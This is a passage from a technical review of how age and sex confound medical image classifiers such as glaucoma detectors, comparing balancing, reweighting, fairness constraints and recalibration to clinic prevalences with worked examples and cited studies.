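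Skewed training changes the embedding. In the images of calf muscles, it made sex more prominent but left ill and healthy people almost as far apart as before, so an embedding can encode a shortcut more strongly without losing the signs of disease. The stronger dependence on age after fine-tuning on PAPILA is harder to interpret. According to the figures Sharma reports, fine-tuning lowered the AUC on age-matched eyes from about 0.78 to 0.73. The network may have lost signs of glaucoma, or a stronger age term may have obscured them in comparisons between eyes from different matched pairs, which can differ in age.

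Correcting the final layer also cannot add features that the network had too few patients to learn. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 20 methods on 12 datasets, four of them medical. It found that rebalancing the final layer helps when group membership is linked to the label, but that groups with too few examples need a better embedding.

### An experiment that could settle the question

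Researchers could settle the question for a given disease by varying how strongly age predicts it in the training data. They would train otherwise identical networks on data in which 50%, 20%, 5%, 1% or none of the patients are exceptions to the age pattern, while keeping the numbers of older, younger, ill and healthy patients fixed. They would then freeze each network, train a new final layer on a separate balanced sample, and measure the AUC among patients of the same sex and nearly the same age, so that age has little effect on the result. The network trained with 50% exceptions would be the reference, because age does not predict the diagnosis in its training data.

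| AUC with original final layer | AUC with new final layer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same as reference | Same as reference | The score only has an added age term, so recalibration is enough |
| Below reference | Same as reference | The final layer gives the signs of disease the wrong weights |
| Below reference | Below reference | The embedding has lost signs of disease or mixed them with age |

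In the last case, a small neural network trained on the same embedding could show whether the embedding still contains the signs in a form that a linear layer cannot use. No published study appears to have done this for age. The experiment should include both an obvious disease and a subtle one, because the theory predicts different results. It should also compare networks trained from scratch with fine-tuned foundation models. With 1,000 ill and 1,000 healthy test patients, the 95% confidence interval for an AUC of 0.80 would be about ±0.02, narrow enough to detect a moderate loss.

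## What balancing costs when age and sex carry real risk

Correcting a classifier for age makes most sense when the link between age and disease comes only from how patients were recruited. For glaucoma, part of the link is real. A classifier trained as though glaucoma were equally common at all ages will underestimate the risk in older patients and overestimate it in younger ones.

If a sign in the optic disc triples the odds of glaucoma at any age, the probability that a patient with the sign has glaucoma still depends on the prevalence in their age group.

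| Prevalence in the group | Odds before seeing the sign | Odds after | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (balanced training data) | 1 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| 20% (younger patients) | 1 to 4 | 3 to 4 | 43% |
| 80% (older patients) | 4 to 1 | 12 to 1 | 92% |

A classifier trained on balanced data would assign a 75% risk of disease to everyone with the sign. A doctor who starts treatment when the risk exceeds 50% would treat all the younger patients with the sign, although most of them do not have the disease.

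The error is far larger in the general population. At the prevalences in the British records of treated glaucoma, an adult under 60 with the same sign would have a 0.9% risk, and someone over 80 would have a 24% risk.

### When age and sex must leave no trace

The objection is strongest against methods that try to remove all information about age or sex from the embedding. Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023), in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?*, point out that if older and younger patients have the same distribution of embeddings, they also have the same distribution of predictions. The classifier must then label the same share of each group ill.

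In the example cohort, where 80% of older and 20% of younger patients are ill, this forces mistakes even if the photographs show the disease perfectly. If the classifier labels 50% of each group as ill, it misses at least 30% of the older patients and raises false alarms for at least 30% of the younger ones. Changing that share can move errors from one group to the other, but the two error rates always add up to at least 60 percentage points, the difference in prevalence.

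A weaker requirement is that embeddings match only among patients with the same diagnosis. This allows a perfect classifier, but Petersen and colleagues see two problems. If older patients have more advanced glaucoma, the network must give different severities the same embedding. And when prevalence differs between groups, an imperfect classifier that meets the requirement cannot also be calibrated within each group. Kurian and colleagues designed their slope penalty to preserve clinically useful information about age, but it has a milder form of this calibration problem, because correct risks usually rise with age among people with the same diagnosis.

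Balancing the training data is less drastic. The classifier can still label older patients ill more often if more of them have signs of the disease. Its predictions leave out only the extra risk that comes from age itself.

### Missed cases after reweighting

Ionescu and colleagues simulated how reweighting affects missed cases. Each of their datasets had 10,000 people in two groups. Prevalence was 10% in one group and 7%, 10% or 13.5% in the other, which made up either a fifth or half of the population. For each combination, they generated 3,000 datasets and trained classifiers with and without the weights that make group and diagnosis independent. They classified a person as a case if their predicted risk exceeded 50%.

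The table shows what happened to the group with the higher prevalence when the classifier was a logistic regression.

| Its share of the population | Prevalence, compared with the other group | Rise in its miss rate (percentage points) | Extra missed cases per 10,000 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13.5% and 10% | 6.1 | 82 |
| 50% | 13.5% and 10% | 3.6 | 48 |
| 80% | 10% and 7% | 2.0 | 20 |

When the higher-prevalence group was the minority, its miss rate rose from 30.7% to 36.8%. The difference in miss rates between the groups shrank from 10.3 to 2.1 percentage points. About three quarters of this apparent gain in fairness came from missing more cases in the minority, and a quarter from missing fewer in the majority.

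Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points. The published rates imply that, in a population of 10,000 with this mix, the reweighted classifier would miss about 16 more cases in the minority and 17 fewer in the majority. A developer who checked only overall accuracy would not notice that missed cases had shifted from the majority to the minority.

Reweighting harms the minority more than the majority because it moves each group's predicted risks towards those expected at the overall prevalence, which is closer to the majority's. The shift in log odds was −0.26 for a higher-prevalence minority and −0.07 for a higher-prevalence majority. A shift of −0.26 moves people whose correct risk is between 50% and about 56% below the 50% threshold. In the example glaucoma cohort, the shift for older patients would be −1.39, which would move everyone with a correct risk between 50% and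 80% below the threshold.

Reweighting raised the miss rate of a higher-prevalence minority by 3.9 to 6.2 points across six types of classifier. With a decision tree, the groups had almost equal miss rates before reweighting and differed by 4.3 points afterward. When the minority had the lower prevalence, reweighting reduced its miss rate by 11.2 points in the logistic regression.

These numbers depend on the 50% threshold, which is high for a condition that affects about one person in ten. With a lower threshold, the classifiers would have missed fewer people in both groups. The classifiers received group membership as an input, and Ionescu and colleagues caution that the effect may differ when a model has to infer membership, as a network working from photographs does.

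### When the records miss cases

Ionescu and colleagues make an exception for disease that doctors under-record in one group. If postpartum depression, their example, is truly more common in a minority group and the records are accurate, reweighting lowers that group's predicted risk and causes more missed cases. But if doctors screen the group less often, its recorded prevalence may be too low, and reweighting may partly correct the error by raising the group's predicted risk.

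The correction depends on the assumption that true prevalence is equal in both groups. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of younger and older patients, and 20% of each group has glaucoma, but doctors record only half of the younger cases. Recorded prevalence is then 10% in the younger group and 20% in the older group, and reweighting brings both to 15%. This removes the false difference between the groups but leaves the average risk too low. If glaucoma were truly rarer in the younger group, the same weights would overcorrect.

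### Balancing in a causal graph

Schrouff and colleagues use causal graphs, in which an arrow means that one variable influences another, to work out when balancing succeeds. Applied to glaucoma, their simplest graph is:

signs of ageing ← age ← recruitment → glaucoma → signs of disease

In this graph, age predicts glaucoma only because of how researchers recruited the patients. Balancing removes that link, so the best classifier uses only the signs of disease. Its average error then stays the same at hospitals with a different link between age and glaucoma, as long as overall prevalence and the appearance of the disease don't change. Schrouff and colleagues call such a classifier risk-invariant.

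Balancing makes a classifier more robust, but lowers its accuracy if the confounder remains linked to the answer. In an experiment with handwritten digits, balancing raised accuracy from 72% to 88% on images where colour no longer predicted the answer. Where colour still predicted it, ordinary training reached 94%, while balanced training should, according to the theory, stay at about 88%, about six points lower.

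When age affects the risk of glaucoma, balancing removes that effect too. It uses only the numbers of ill and healthy patients at each age, which aren't enough to determine whether a pattern comes from a real difference in risk or from another link between age and glaucoma in the data. Sharma's matched test for shared biology can't distinguish these causes either. If age affects glaucoma risk in the same way at every hospital, balancing protects the classifier against a change that will not happen.

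Balancing by age is not enough if there is a second confounder or a feature that reflects both age and disease. A developer might then also penalize the network when its scores vary with age among patients with the same diagnosis. In the digit experiments, such a penalty greatly improved accuracy in the worst-performing group when one feature mixed both signals. When there was a second confounder, the penalty reduced accuracy in that group to chance, apparently because the network came to rely entirely on the second confounder.

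A penalty can conflict directly with balancing when the useful feature is a cause of the disease rather than an effect. Suppose half of the patients in each age group have high eye pressure, so pressure is unrelated to age. High pressure raises the risk of glaucoma from 70% to 90% in older patients and from 10% to 30% in younger ones. Reweighting gives more influence to older healthy patients, who tend to have normal pressure, and to younger ill patients, who tend to have high pressure. In the reweighted data, 41% of older patients and 59% of younger ones have high pressure.

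A penalty that makes the average score equal in both age groups would have been harmless in the original data, but after reweighting it discourages the classifier from using eye pressure. Schrouff and colleagues found this conflict when predicting which product reviews readers would find helpful. The penalty made accuracy more stable on the original data, but a moderate penalty made it less stable on balanced data.

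Diagnosis from images usually follows the first graph, because the disease changes the tissue. Models that predict future disease from its risk factors are more like the eye-pressure example.

### Balancing ill and healthy patients

Developers who balance age groups often also equalise the numbers of ill and healthy patients, for example by dropping patients until every combination of age group and diagnosis is the same size. Equalising ill and healthy patients distorts predicted risks even if age plays no role, and researchers have studied this extensively in clinical risk models.

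van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, used data from 3,369 premenopausal women who had surgery for a tumour in or near the ovary. The tumour was malignant in 20% of them. The researchers predicted malignancy from the woman's age, the size of the tumour and the number of small projections inside it. They trained models on the original data and on data with equal numbers of malignant and benign tumours, which they created by dropping women, repeating them or adding artificial ones.

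The AUC was between 0.79 and 0.80 with every method, but the balanced models overestimated the log odds of malignancy by an average of 1.32 to 1.50. This is close to the 1.44 that Bayes' rule predicts when prevalence changes from 19% in the training set to 50%. A woman with a true risk of 20% would typically get a prediction of about 50%.

Balancing helped the models detect more cancers at the 50% threshold, raising sensitivity from about 30% to between 69% and 75%. Lowering the original model's threshold to 19% had a similar effect without distorting the predicted risks. The researchers also calculated net benefit, which counts correct referrals and subtracts unnecessary ones, weighted by the harm they do. If doctors had used the balanced models to refer women with a predicted risk of 30% or more, the net benefit would have been negative, so referring nobody would have been better.

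Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) later extended these results to more flexible models in *Tipping the Balance*, retraining models on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients. Balancing raised the AUC on only one dataset, from 0.88 to 0.91 for predicting low blood sugar in intensive care. Even there, the average squared error of the predicted risks rose from 0.016 to 0.118.

Adding a constant to the log odds can correct the average predicted risk, but other errors sometimes remain. Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024), in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, simulated six types of model and found that this correction did not change the calibration slope, which measures whether predictions are too extreme or too cautious. Balancing followed by recalibration did slightly better than no balancing in a few cases involving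 random forests and support vector machines.

*Implications of resampling data to address the class imbalance* partly defends balancing, arguing that poorly calibrated models can still be useful if doctors only need to separate high-risk from low-risk patients. That is reasonable for ranking patients, but the ovarian tumour study suggests that a lower threshold can often achieve the same result. Most of this evidence comes from tables of measurements, so balancing could still help an image network learn subtle signs it would otherwise miss.

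### Restoring the real prevalence after training

A developer can train on balanced data and restore the real prevalences afterwards. Kina and Petersen's recalibration formula, which moves every group to a common prevalence, also works in reverse. If prevalence was 50% in training, the developer adds to each score the log odds of disease for people of the patient's age and sex at the clinic. A patient with the sign that triples the odds has a balanced score of log 3 = 1.10. Adding 1.39 for an older patient gives a risk of 92%, and subtracting 1.39 for a younger one gives 43%.

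Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction*, tested a similar correction for models trained on equal numbers of ill and healthy people. In simulations and data from a stroke trial, the correction generally improved the calibration of predicted risks without changing the AUC.

The method requires the prevalence at each age among the clinic's own patients, which may differ greatly from prevalence in the general population. If a clinic assumes 20% when the true figure is 10%, it will calculate a risk of 43% instead of 25% for a patient with the sign. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) warns that medical image classifiers need recalibration whenever prevalence changes, and that a threshold chosen at one prevalence may not suit another.

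It also assumes that the sign is equally informative at the clinic. This can fail if opticians refer patients because they have seen the sign. Nearly everyone at the clinic then has it, whether ill or healthy, so it no longer triples the odds. If the sign is less informative in older eyes, the developer needs a separate calibration curve for each age group, rather than a single correction.

For an ideal classifier, balancing the data and then restoring the original prevalences gives the same predictions as ordinary training. Balancing is worthwhile if it helps the network learn the signs of disease, or if the clinic's prevalences differ from those in the training data. Reweighting reduces the effective sample size, so a developer should check that the AUC among patients of the same age improves.

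Restoring the prevalences also restores the difference in missed cases. With the weak sign in the example cohort, the classifier would again miss nearly all the ill younger patients at a threshold of 50%. If the clinic instead referred everyone with a risk above 10%, it would detect about 97% of the ill younger patients but also refer about 91% of the healthy ones. Accurate risks let the clinic choose between these errors, but only a more informative sign would reduce both.

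### Age and sex as explicit inputs

Many clinical risk scores use age and sex openly. Andersen and colleagues describe one for coronary artery disease that combines them with the type of chest pain and other risk factors, and that the European Society of Cardiology recommends. An image classifier can do the same by adding age and sex to its final layer:

s = image score + b₁ × age + b₂ × sex + constant

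The image score should come from a network trained on balanced data. Otherwise, the score may include an estimate of the patient's age, making it hard to tell how much of the prediction comes from the disease. The developer then fits b₁, b₂ and the constant on data with the clinic's real prevalences. Reweighting the data in this step would shrink the effects of age and sex again.

A separate age term is easy to inspect, and a new hospital can change it without retraining the network. But it is correct only if the patients used to fit it resemble the hospital's own. In PAPILA, nobody under 47 had confirmed glaucoma, so a model fitted to those data could assign almost no glaucoma risk to younger patients. The developer would need prevalence figures for that age range from another source.

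Petersen and colleagues suggest that letting the network infer sex from the image could help, because it might learn the aspects of sex that matter for the disease on a continuous scale instead of relying on a category in the records. They acknowledge that this is an idealised view, and a network could just as well learn an artefact of how patients were recruited. The argument is weaker for age, which hospitals already record as a number.

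If a clinic does not know its prevalences, it can report the balanced score as evidence instead of risk. For the sign in the example, it would report that the photograph triples the odds of glaucoma, and the doctor would combine this with the patient's age and history. The clinic must make clear that the score does not yet include age, because a doctor who adjusts for age after the classifier has already done so counts it twice.
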